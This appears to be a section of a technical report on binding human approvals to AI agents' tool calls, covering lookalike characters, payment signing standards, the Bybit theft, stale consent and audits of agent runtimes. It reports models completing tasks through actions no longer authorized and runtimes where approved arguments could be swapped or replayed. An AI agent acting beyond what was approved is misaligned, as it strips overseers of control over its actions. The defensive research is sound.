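The Consortium advises displaying code according to its structure. An editor divides each line into units, such as names, numbers and the contents of strings, and arranges the units in one fixed direction. It applies the Bidirectional Algorithm only within each unit, so a Hebrew string can't rearrange the text around it. One of the Consortium's examples is a JSON object that contains an Arabic entry. When the object is displayed as plain text, the value of one key appears to be a key itself. An approval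 card avoids this if it shows each argument in its own labeled field, with the direction set separately for each, instead of printing the raw JSON.

The Consortium also recommends an option to make invisible characters visible, as long as they keep their normal effect. Its example is an Arabic sentence meaning that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. If an editor displays the direction controls as symbols but stops applying them, the sentence appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

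### How often people and models notice

A reviewer can't tell apart characters with identical glyphs, however carefully they read. In recent measurements, people did badly even at the easier task of telling apart plain letters and digits that differ slightly on the screen.

Blanchard, Selker and colleagues (2026), in *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation*, asked 178 volunteers, mostly aged 18 to 30, to compare pairs of strings ranging from five characters to a few nonsense sentences. The pairs were identical, differed in one random character, or differed in one lookalike character, such as a digit 1 in place of a letter l. Mean error rates were never below 4% and reached 60% in the hardest conditions. Laying one string over the other in a different color made people two to three times faster and improved their accuracy on long text. The volunteers could see both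 strings and knew to look for a difference, whereas an employee with an approval card often sees only one string and has to compare it with their memory of the other.

In *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025), people were much less likely to fall for deceptive web addresses when they had to pay attention to them. The study had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan play an office worker handling email. Fraudulent links with a misspelled lookalike address succeeded 79% of the time, but only 17% when people first had to do a small task with the address, such as highlighting or retyping part of it. Across all kinds of deceptive address, the tasks reduced the rate from 74% to 35%, while showing the address again with a confirm button, which is similar to most approval cards, reduced it only to 57%. The tasks took 7 to 10 seconds on average, and Lain and colleagues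 recommend using them only sporadically, so they would suit a first payment to a new account better than every tool call.

A language model that reviews payments has an advantage in principle because it receives text as data, not as shapes, but there is little evidence on whether models use this advantage. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognized many lookalikes but missed some that people read easily. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that models can read characters invisible to people, though they almost never acted on them without tools or hints. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) could not test deliberate letter swaps because the only unusual characters in its sample came from old mail systems that had garbled the text. None of these studies measured how often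 a model reviewing a payment would notice a lookalike payee. An ordinary program can compare two names code point by code point without error, so there is little reason to give this job to a model.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | What it misses | Cost for users of non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only ASCII, the basic Latin set | Lookalikes within ASCII, such as 1 and l | They can't write their names in their own script |
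| Allow one script per name | Names written entirely in another script's lookalikes | Some genuine names mix scripts |
| Show every non-ASCII character as a code | Lookalikes within ASCII | Whole names become unreadable |
| Highlight every character with a Latin lookalike | Lookalikes the highlighter doesn't list | Constant false alarms |
| Warn if the name resembles a known payee's | New payees who resemble nobody on the list | Occasional false alarms |
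| Show a verified identifier beside the name | Identifiers that nobody checks | Little, since the name stays as written |

Restricted character sets work well for some fields and badly for others. Tool names, currency codes, account numbers and amounts can usually be plain ASCII. The restriction matters for amounts because the Bengali digit four looks like an 8. JSON's number type already allows only the digits 0 to 9, but a string can contain any digit. Payee names are harder, because an ASCII-only rule would exclude the ü in "Büro". Spotify rejected such a rule as unattractive in a global market.

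Unicode's intermediate levels are less strict but still treat scripts unequally. One of them accepts Latin letters with any single other script in common use, except Cyrillic and Greek. A company name can therefore combine a Latin abbreviation with a Hindi word but not with a Russian one. Removing all invisible characters also damages legitimate text. Without its non-joiner, the Persian word for "update" becomes the personal name Behrooz, and without its joiner, "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala loses its accepted form. The Unicode Consortium therefore suggests allowing joiners only in contexts where a language needs them.

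Codes and highlights can expose a foreign letter to someone who reads only English. Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, want editors to mark direction controls and lookalikes from mixed scripts. But if the program marks every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one, a Russian employee sees marks on nearly every name. The Unicode Consortium calls such highlighting ill-advised because users of these scripts would have to turn it off. They are also the people most likely to need help, since anyone who switches between keyboard layouts can easily type a letter from the wrong one. A warning based on skeletons is less intrusive because it appears only when two different names look alike.

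A verified identifier appears beside the unchanged name and is something the agent can't choose freely, such as the account number from the firm's own supplier records. A name alone can mislead, as in email. According to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026), some mail programs show only the sender's name, which can be any text, and hide the address. The identifier needs its own field, where text from the agent or the invoice can't imitate it.

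If the card shows an account number, the employee still has to compare strings, which the volunteers in the 2026 study did poorly. The program should therefore compare the account with the supplier's record and show the result, for instance "account on file for this supplier since 2023". This works equally well in every script, but it depends on the record being right. The most important check therefore comes when someone adds a supplier or changes an account number, and the new details have to be confirmed from a source other than the invoice.

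## Deployed approval systems: payments and digital wallets

Banks and digital wallet makers had to design payment approvals long before AI agents began making payments. They have to ensure that the payment shown on the screen, the payment signed and the payment carried out are the same.

### What you see is what you sign

With a digital signature, the signer reads a screen while a program signs bytes, so unlike on paper, what they read and what is signed can differ. In 1998 Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) for the goal of making the two match. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* explains that the text on the signer's screen must be authentic, and that the signer must be unable to sign a document that someone has tampered with.

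In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues called the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits, not the bits themselves. A verifier checks only a public key, some bytes and a signature, none of which records what was on the screen. A valid signature is therefore evidence that someone used the key to sign those bytes, but not that the key's owner saw what the bytes mean.

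Researchers have tried to make signatures cover what the signer sees on screen. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, proposed a trustworthy display for XML documents, using signed stylesheets, the rules that turn data into a page. Soderstrom (2014), in *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, proposed signing the document's visual appearance. This approach suits a contract that only people will read, but a payment program needs data, so a system that signed a picture of the payment would still have to prove that the picture matches the data.

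### Dynamic linking

European Union law made part of this principle a duty for banks. Its payment rules require *strong customer authentication*, a check that uses at least two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. For remote electronic payments, the regulation's chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* adds a requirement called *dynamic linking*. Under Article 5:

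- the bank must make the payer "aware of the amount of the payment transaction and of the payee";
- the authentication code is "specific to the amount of the payment transaction and the payee";
- the code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee;
- "any change to the amount or the payee results in the invalidation" of the code.

The regulation leaves the technology open. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures, among other solutions. If the bank and the customer's device share a secret key k, the device could compute the code as an HMAC:

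c = HMAC(k, amount, payee)

For the paper supplier's invoice, the inputs to the code are the amount, 1,250 euros, and the account, ACC-2041. If someone changes the account before the request reaches the bank, the bank computes a different code and refuses the payment.

A separate paragraph of Article 5 requires banks to protect the integrity of the information displayed to the payer in every phase of authentication. A bank with perfectly specific codes would still break the rule if it did nothing to protect the display.

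Article 5 ties the code only to the amount and the payee. A program could change the invoice number from INV-118 to INV-119 without invalidating the code, and the supplier would credit the money to the wrong bill. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026), which proposes a stricter scheme for companies that hold cryptocurrency, notes that dynamic linking doesn't address single use or the state of a budget. Article 4 of the same regulation covers single use by allowing a bank to accept each code only once. But a code computed from one amount and one payee can't show the bank whether earlier payments have already used up a monthly limit.

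The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to be specific only to the total amount and the payees. Suppose the firm pays 1,250 euros to its paper supplier and 9,000 to its landlord in one batch. If a faulty program swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so Article 5 doesn't require the code to change. A bank can make the code depend on each amount by computing it from a digest of the whole batch.

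Questions submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, show where the rule is hard to apply. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* records a question about whether the code may cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. If it did, two accounts that shared this part could share a code. Another question concerns batches with thousands of account numbers, and in a third, the submitter calls it impractical to make a payer aware of every payee in a large batch. A cryptographic digest solves the problem of the code because it can cover thousands of payees as easily as one, but a person would still have to read thousands of names.

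### Typed signing in Ethereum wallets

Ethereum is a public ledger that also runs programs, called *smart contracts*, which can hold and move money. A user's wallet holds a private key and uses it to sign the user's instructions. Nobody can reverse a completed transaction, so signing is a person's last chance to stop it.

Wallets used to display many messages as unreadable strings of hexadecimal digits. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, defines a standard for signing data with named and typed fields, which a wallet can show one by one. The encoding must be *deterministic*, meaning that a message always gives the same bytes, which prevents needless refusals. It must also be *injective*, meaning that different messages always give different bytes, so that one signature can't cover two messages.

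Ethereum's early design lacked the second property because users could sign either transactions or arbitrary byte strings, and a byte string could be identical to an encoded transaction. Developers fixed this by adding to each byte string a prefix that no encoded transaction starts with.

A payment under EIP-712 might have this type:

```
Payment(address recipient,uint256 amount,string invoice)
```

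The wallet signs a digest that it builds in two steps, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins byte sequences:

s = H(typeHash ‖ encodeData)
digest = H(0x1901 ‖ domainSeparator ‖ s)

The typeHash is the hash of the type line above. The encodeData contains the values in the type's order, each filling exactly 32 bytes, with a hash in place of any string. The fixed order and length remove the need to sort members or mark where a value ends. The *domain separator* is a hash of details such as the application's name and the contract that will check the signature. It stops one application from accepting a signature made for another that uses the same fields, much as the signed type does in DSSE.

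Field names are part of the type because a digest that covered only the field types could be the same for calls with different meanings. For example, two common kinds of Ethereum contract have a function with the signature `transfer(address,uint256)`, but the number is an amount of money in one and identifies a unique item in the other.

EIP-712 does not protect against replay and leaves that to each application. It also does not support decimal fractions, so programs write amounts as whole numbers of some small unit, and the wallet needs that unit to display a sensible figure.

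Naming the fields in a request doesn't guarantee that people understand them. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 wallet users, of whom 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient. They then showed 30 people simulated signing screens. Forty percent would have signed a phishing request, compared with 47% for a login to a well-known marketplace. The rate was 43% for both a suspicious contract and a regular spending request. The exact rates mean little with so few people and no real money at stake, but there is no sign that the participants could tell good requests from bad. In a later trial with 128 people, those who saw a plain-language explanation of the request identified risky signatures more accurately than those who saw an ordinary wallet screen.

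### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 400,000 ether and staked ether, a related token, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion in its notice that day. It was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a loss of $6.3 billion at Binance in October 2026, where the exchange's own systems signed what the attacker wrote.

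The money was in a wallet controlled by a smart contract from Safe, which executes a transaction only after several people have signed it. Bybit required at least three signatures. Its staff were making a scheduled transfer to another Bybit wallet and reviewed it on Safe's web page. Benzinga quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying that all the signers saw the correct destination address on a page at Safe's genuine web address. But the message they signed changed the logic of the wallet's contract, which gave the attackers control of everything in the wallet.

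The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the Safe team's finding that the attackers had used a developer's compromised machine. Outside researchers found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts. The contract checked the signatures against the operation it then executed, and they matched. In terms of the invoice example, the approved and executed versions were identical, and only the displayed version was false.

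The signers could also check the request on a *hardware wallet*, a small device that holds the key and can show what it is about to sign, out of reach of a compromised web page. *Communications of the ACM* reports that they approved without verifying the full details there. Checking may not have helped much. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the request as wallets that support EIP-712 would display it. The fields had names, but one contained a second operation as raw data, and the standard gives a wallet no way to detect that this data could be decoded further. Another field showed that the operation was not an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had legitimately signed one of the same type a month earlier, so even an attentive signer might have accepted it.

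Rivas and colleagues think a careful review of these fields could have prevented the theft, but that designers should expect people to sign without checking them carefully. They would have preferred a simpler contract that could only make transfers, because a wallet can display a transfer in full.

A binding failure was also found in Safe's server, which passed each proposed transaction from one signer to the next. The server apparently accepted the expected transfer together with a signature for a different operation. Safe has since added a check that the two match. This check would have exposed the mismatch after the first signature, although attackers who controlled the web page could still have altered what it displayed.

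Safe also rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials, and Four Pillars reports that Safe improved its detection of malicious transactions and planned a separate verification tool. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists nine audits and more than 50 new measures. Some of these, such as splitting control of a key among several parties and keeping keys in special hardware, mainly protect against key theft, but nobody had stolen Bybit's keys. Bybit now also has security experts supervise the whole authorization procedure, which addresses the cause more directly, provided the experts don't rely on the same web page as the signers.

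### Descriptions that travel beside the transaction

In May 2026 a group of wallet developers and security firms launched an open standard meant to end blind signing. Bruikman (2026) announced it for the Ethereum Foundation in *Clear Signing* and listed the Bybit theft among the losses that blind signing had contributed to. Anyone can use the standard's format, ERC-7730, to describe what a contract's functions mean. A wallet uses the description to turn a function code and a row of integers into a sentence. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* gives the example "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH", where USDC and WETH are digital currencies.

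The description accompanies the transaction but isn't part of it, so the standard works with existing contracts and the user's signature doesn't cover the sentence on the screen. Two wallets with different descriptions could show the same bytes as different actions. To address this, independent reviewers can attest that a description is accurate, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust. Catenaa notes that the specification warns of people poisoning the registry of descriptions, and that a well-formed but misleading description could still deceive a user.

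A missing description is also a problem. At Bybit, the hidden operation called a contract the attackers had written, and no honest reviewer would have approved a description of it. Clear Signing helps in such a case only if the wallet refuses to continue, or at least warns the user, when it can't explain part of the request.

*Intent-Bound Authorization* relies less on the screen. Several independent signing programs each decode the exact bytes and compare their effects with what the customer intended. A false web page can't mislead these programs, but they need a reliable record of that intention.

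### Binding without display, and display without binding

The Bybit theft is the clearest evidence that binding an approval to an action and displaying that action accurately are separate duties. The blockchain executed what the signers had authorized, so a stronger signature or a better canonical form would not have prevented the theft. The opposite failure occurs in products that tie an approval to a whole tool, where an accurate card doesn't limit what the approval covers. An assessor has to test the two duties separately, because doing one well doesn't show that a system does the other well.

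More approvers don't necessarily make up for a bad display. Bybit's three signatures would have been a strong safeguard against one careless or dishonest employee, but all the signers relied on the same web page. One signer with an independent, readable display might have protected Bybit better than two additional signers without one.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Payments are an easy case for approval because a few fields describe them. Agents also send messages, change files and run programs, and the approver's task differs greatly between these actions.

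| Action | What determines the effect | What a card can show |
|---|---|---|
| One bank transfer | Amount, currency, accounts, date | All of it |
| A batch of 3,000 transfers | The same fields, 3,000 times | Totals and unusual entries |
| An email with attachments | Recipients, text, every attached file | Recipients and a short text |
| A shell command | The command and the state of the machine | The command, but often not its effect |

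Binding works for all four rows, since a digest can cover an attachment or a long command as well as an amount, but display gets harder with each row. Bloemen and colleagues faced the same limit. They called the set of all meaningful messages "impossible to formalize" and settled for typed structures, which developers define for each application. Tool schemas give agents something similar, with the same weakness, because a field that accepts arbitrary code can be well typed and still give the approver almost no information about the action.

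It is therefore more useful to distinguish narrow operations from general ones than payments from agent actions. Bybit's signers were making a payment, but with a wallet that could execute any operation, so they faced the same difficulty as someone approving an agent's shell command. An agent's `pay_invoice` call is about as easy to display as a bank transfer, and banks' experience supports using approval cards for such narrow tools. General tools have no comparable record of success, and *Intent-Bound Authorization* reserves a separate procedure, outside ordinary approval, for operations like the one at Bybit that change the wallet's own logic.

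## Experiments on references and changing state

Suppose the `pay_invoice` tool accepted a supplier's name instead of an account number:

```
{"amount":1250,"currency":"EUR","supplier":"Paper supplier"}
```

An employee approves this call. Before the payment program runs, a colleague changes the account number in the supplier's record. The program looks up the supplier's name and pays the new account, which the employee never saw. The signature is still valid, and the executed bytes are identical to the approved bytes.

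### The limit of any canonical form

The effect of a call depends on the call *c* and on the state *s* of the systems it touches, such as the supplier records:

effect = f(*c*, *s*)

The digest, H(Canon(*c*)), doesn't depend on the state *s*. If the same call has different effects in two states, so that f(*c*, *s*₁) ≠ f(*c*, *s*₂), both effects have the same digest whatever the canonical form. The context that Kodathala and colleagues include in their digest doesn't change this, because it leaves out the contents of the records that the arguments refer to.

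A designer can reduce the dependence on *s* by putting the account number itself into the call. The call can also include the version number of the supplier's record it relies on. Canonicalization and a signature then protect that number from alteration, but only the executor can check whether the record is still at that version.

Several kinds of reference can change in this way:

| What the call contains | What may change | Possible result |
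|---|---|---|
| The name of a mailing list | Its members | The email reaches additional people |
| A file path | The folder that a link in the path leads to | The program deletes different files |
| A query, such as "orders older than 90 days" | The orders that match | The program deletes more orders |
| No currency | The program's default | The payment is in another currency |
| A pointer, such as "latest report" | The report it leads to | The client receives a different report |
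| A tool's name | The program behind the name | A different program handles the call |

On the last row, *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that an ordinary MCP call contains a tool name and arguments, but doesn't identify the tool's version or the program that will handle the call. After a reconnection or a software update, a pending call may reach a different program and still match the schema.

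### Time of check and time of use

A program often checks a condition and then acts as though it still holds. If the condition can change in between, the program has a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaw. Security researchers have studied such flaws in file handling since at least the 1990s.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the same gap in agents' work. They hand-labeled 66 banking, travel, Slack and office tasks from an existing test suite. In 56 of the tasks, one step read something that a later step assumed had not changed. A change between those steps could cause an error, but nobody measured how often the data would have changed.

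The average gap between two such steps was 1.7 seconds in the Slack tests. Combining the two tool calls into one reduced it to 0.07 seconds. An approval system can't combine the steps this way, because the employee's decision comes between them and may take hours. It therefore has to check the relevant facts again when the action runs.

Browser agents have this problem even without an approval step, because web pages can change between planning and clicking. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the problem was widespread among ten open-source agents, and reduced the risk by validating the page immediately before each action.

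Vendors have also had to repair such flaws in released products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product executed. In 12 of them nothing had changed in the meantime, so a more exact binding would have been the right repair. In the other five, the approval survived a change:

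- someone rewrote an approved script;
- a changed search path made a command name lead to another program;
- a link in an approved folder's path came to point elsewhere;
- someone edited the command stored in an approved configuration entry;
- the operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting.

A digest of the script's contents would have detected the first of these changes if the executor had recomputed it from the file it was about to run. Most of the vendors' fixes check the relevant fact at execution, but each covers only one fact. Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands development kit run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or any external state.

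### Stale consent and EffectGuard

The 2026 paper *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* introduces the term *stale consent* for cases in which the call a person approved commits a different effect from the one they approved. It lists five causes: expanding an alias, running a query again, filling in a default, following a pointer that someone has moved, and other changes of state. Its remedy, EffectGuard, is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and works with any model. For each risky action, EffectGuard does the following:

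1. It performs a *dry run*, which works out what the action would change without changing it.
2. It asks the user to approve those changes.
3. Immediately before execution, it checks that the effect still falls within what the user approved.

The third step is a *revalidation*. If E₀ is the set of approved changes and E₁ the set that would now occur, the condition is

E₁ ⊆ E₀

Suppose a dry run finds 40 old orders and the employee approves deleting them. If the query matches 41 orders at execution, the deletion goes beyond the approval, so EffectGuard refuses it. If a colleague has already deleted one of the 40, the approval covers the remaining 39 and the deletion can proceed.

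In the experiment, real language models proposed tool calls in four simulated domains, each under four interface designs, producing 1,377 valid proposals. Interfaces whose calls contained references for the system to resolve later created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than interfaces whose calls named concrete targets.

| What the approval was tied to | Unsafe, broader effects | Main drawback |
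|---|---|---|
| The tool, the session or the arguments | 7.8% of proposals | No protection when a reference changes |
| The arguments after resolving references | Some, with movable pointers and defaults | Applicable to only 49.0% of cases |
| A locked snapshot of the state | None | Refuses harmless changes too |
| The effect (EffectGuard) | None | Requires a dry run |

The 7.8% is about 107 proposals. Approving the exact arguments gave no advantage here over approving the whole tool, as expected when only the things the arguments refer to change. Resolving the arguments before approval would have saved the payment to the paper supplier. But the document behind a resolved identifier can still change before execution, and the arguments don't include defaults that the program fills in later.

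The 7.8% figure depends on how often the simulated records changed and which tools the agents had, so it is not an estimate for deployed agents. A firm that edits its supplier records twice a year would see far fewer cases, while one whose agents delete data by query might see more. The comparison between kinds of approval is better evidence, since all of them were tested under the same sort of change. EffectGuard's perfect score probably also depends partly on the simulation, where a dry run can predict an effect more completely than in most real systems.

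### EffectMatch and the blocked vendor

A dry run predicts an action's effects but can miss some of them. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built EffectMatch, a system that also compares the changes an action actually makes with the changes the application approved. In their main example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid in a database.

**Deriving the expected changes.** Before the agent's command runs, the application lists the permitted changes based on the request, the current data and the firm's business rules. For invoice 4711, the list has one entry, a change of status from pending to paid. All other data in the comparison must stay the same.

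Other requests need more calculation. In one test, the request was to cancel whatever could still be cancelled in an order containing a phone that had already arrived and a case that had not shipped. The rules selected the case, set the refund at 35 and left the phone unchanged. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result. The agent must not supply the list of expected changes itself, because the system would then only compare the agent's action with the agent's own account of it.

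**Binding the approval to the current state.** A signed record ties the expected changes to the approving source, the state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and one execution. If the firm blocks the invoice's vendor after the approval, the call and the invoice stay the same but the state of the task changes, so the old approval no longer authorizes the payment. This works only if the recorded state includes whether the vendor is blocked.

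EffectMatch allows each approval to be used only once, and marks it as used before the first step that could have an effect. If the program then crashes, another attempt needs a new approval, which avoids paying twice. With this protection removed, a replayed approval caused a second effect in all 20 runs.

**Comparing the outcome.** EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction, which the database can still undo, and records every write to a registered set of tables. With A for the approved changes and E for the observed ones, there are three possible results:

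| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The record of changes is complete and E = A |
| Diverged | The record is complete and E ≠ A |
| Indeterminate | The system can't establish that the record is complete |

A database may have a *trigger*, a rule that makes further changes automatically. If a trigger adds a notification when the invoice becomes paid, E has an entry that A lacks. EffectMatch then undoes both changes, even though the command reported success.

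In three database tasks, the researchers used triggers to add a write, remove a row or alter a value. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs. A rule that inspected only the submitted command accepted all 27, because the command's text was the same as in the correct runs. In 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 correct ones. A larger comparison with 206 tasks had similar results, but it took the expected outcome from a saved correct run, so it tested only how outcomes are compared, not how the expected outcome is derived. For the other 15 tasks, the researchers wrote the rules by hand, and a firm would have to write its own for each kind of action.

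Zhang and colleagues also showed the limit of reviewing a call in advance. They prepared 38 pairs of cases in which the reviewer received identical information, but one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. A reviewer who allows *x* of the harmless cases also allows the *x* matching cases with the hidden effect, and so can stop at most 38 − *x* of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 and held back 30. A more capable model or a more careful person could change *x* but would face the same tradeoff.

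When a reference is only out of date, a simpler system may be enough. In one test, an ordinary workflow that checked the current state before writing rejected all 20 stale actions, as did EffectMatch. EffectMatch did better when an action had effects that the request did not mention.

The two systems also treat incomplete actions differently. If a batch is approved to pay three suppliers but only two payments go through, the result satisfies EffectGuard's condition because it stays within the approval. EffectMatch rejects it because it requires the result to equal what was approved. Doing less than approved is usually harmless for a deletion, but two payments that depend on each other may have to succeed or fail together.

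### Actions that nobody can rehearse

A database transaction is an easy case because a program can inspect the result and still cancel it. Draft documents and file replacements can work the same way. A message to an outside service often can't, since the recipient has it as soon as the program sends it. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of control:

- If the system can hold a change back, EffectMatch inspects it before making it permanent.
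- If EffectMatch controls the only route to an outside service, it builds the request itself from the approved changes and reads the result back afterwards. The service also has to recognize repeated requests, so that a retry doesn't duplicate the payment.
- Without that control, EffectMatch can only examine whatever evidence is available after the action. It can stop the next steps of the task, but it can't undo what has happened.

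Reading a result back has its own limits. In a test on GitHub, EffectMatch reread five fields of an issue and detected a changed title in all 40 runs, but rereading could not show which request had changed it. If a payment service accepts a request but its reply is lost, EffectMatch records the result as indeterminate and neither resends the payment nor continues with work that depends on it.

A dry run needs the same support from the executing system. A bank that offers no way to preview a transfer can't show the approver a fee or currency conversion in advance. For such actions, the approval can cover the exact request and the facts the firm can check itself, but not the whole effect.

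### Which changes should cancel an approval

The simplest form of revalidation blocks an action if anything has changed. This is safe, but in a busy system something has always changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of different checks on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In one example, an agent tries to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. A new entry in the audit log raises the snapshot's version number without affecting whether it is fit for release. A failed validation also raises the number, but it should stop the release.

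They ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database while another program made harmless or harmful changes:

| Check at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions among all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has the version of this record changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the listed safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

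None of the three allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. But the third missed all five hazards outside its list of conditions. If a firm's list required only that the invoice be unpaid and the account unchanged, the payment to the blocked vendor would go through. A version check doesn't depend on anyone anticipating every condition, but it detects only changes to the record it covers. It would also miss the block if the firm kept its list of blocked vendors elsewhere.

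The check also has to be part of the write. When a program checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of its decisions led to unsafe writes, the same rate as with no check. The researchers had timed the other program's changes to fall between the two steps, so this rate is a worst case. The safe version is a single database instruction, such as "mark the invoice as paid if its version is still 17". *AID-Guard* (2026) likewise requires the service that makes the change to enforce the approved version when the authorization depends on data that can change.

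The version number should come from the system's record of what the agent read. Zheng and colleagues found unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the number, and none when it came from the system's record. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version.

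The system also cannot rely on the agent to notice a change. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact the approval depended on, changed partway through. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks through an action that was no longer authorized, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. When the system notified them of the change, the figures fell to 1 and 0, but two other models still completed 10 and 15 tasks through unauthorized actions after being notified.

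A program can reach a wrong decision even when each of its checks is correct. Suppose an employee approves a payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. The record changes to version 8, and the employee approves the payment again but then withdraws the second approval. A program finds that the first approval is still valid and that the second is for the current version. Both facts are true, yet no valid approval covers a payment at version 8. Santos-Grueiro fixes this by requiring that all the facts belong to the same approval.

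The approval and the supplier's record may also be in different services, so no single database operation can check both. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for the exact effect and record version. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the payment. If the reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. An employee who withdraws the approval during that period may be too late to stop the payment. A shorter reservation reduces this period but is more likely to expire before the payment service can use it.

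Each needless refusal may lead to another request for approval, and people get tired of these. In a small survey reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) measures both how often a system executes actions that have become invalid and how often it executes actions that are still valid. The second measure accounts for needless refusals, since a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

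*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) limits the interruptions by having each proposal list the facts it depends on. Only a change to one of those facts stops the action. Concrete targets shorten the list. For example, a payment call that includes the account number no longer depends on the supplier's name being matched to the right account, although the firm still has to check that it hasn't blocked the supplier.

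## Audits and trials of agent approval

EffectGuard and EffectMatch are research systems. Developers who want an agent to wait for approval now usually rely on the pause built into a *runtime*, the software that calls the model, runs its tools and tracks the task. During 2026, researchers and vendors measured whether these pauses tie an approval to one action, and how often the people and models reviewing requests notice a bad one.

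### Binding in ten runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, replacing the language model with a stand-in so that the results depended only on the runtime. They could measure the binding of eight approval mechanisms, because smolagents has no built-in approval step and they read OpenClaw's code without running it.

The grade depended on who could change a call's arguments after approval. The auditors didn't penalize a runtime for letting an approver edit a call before allowing it, since that edit is a legitimate decision. They considered anyone who could continue a paused run through the runtime's documented interface and anyone who could write to the database where the runtime stores the run.

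| Grade | Who can change the approved arguments | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Neither of them | 3 |
| Partial | Only someone who can write to the database | 1 |
| Fail | Someone who continues the run, or a component that acts after the approval | 4 |

The OpenAI Agents SDK passed because it ties each approval to one call identifier and one canonical version of the call, and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. AutoGen's approval step for code runs exactly the code that the approver allowed. The Model Context Protocol's Python library keeps the arguments on the server while it waits for an answer. Only the OpenAI SDK needs a canonical form, because the other two keep the approved call in place.

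Three of the four failures have nearly the same cause. When the run continues, the runtime executes whatever arguments it finds in the saved state or in the message history supplied by the caller. AI SDK's optional HMAC protects against the same problem. In the fourth, which the auditors consider a minor gap, a later plug-in function can change arguments that an earlier one approved. All four happen because the runtime doesn't compare the call it executes with the call someone approved, and none involves an ambiguous encoding. Executing a stored copy of the approved call, as Kodathala and colleagues' own gateway does, would make up for the missing comparison.

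A failing grade matters more if an application lets a browser or an outside service continue a run, because either could replace the arguments. If only a trusted server can continue runs, nobody else can do this. The audit tested each runtime's documented approval step, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps around it.

Updates didn't always fix these faults. An earlier public report on one runtime listed the versions in which someone could replace an approved call. Kodathala and colleagues repeated their test on two later releases, including the newest, and the replacement still worked. A related fault let one approval run the same call twice. Its simple form no longer worked in the newest release, but the fault came back if someone restored the run to an earlier state. A version number outside the published range is therefore weak evidence that a fault has been fixed.

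That second fault is common. The auditors could measure whether an approval works only once for seven mechanisms. Five of them let an approved call run twice after such a restoration, because the approval has no identifier or expiry date of its own. The other two require a new approval for every call. The auditors also measured in seven cases whether a runtime limits the number of waiting requests, and none did. They concluded from the documentation and code that no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could check, and that nearly all leave the approval card to the developer. Only OpenClaw ships a card that shows invisible characters and limits the text's length.

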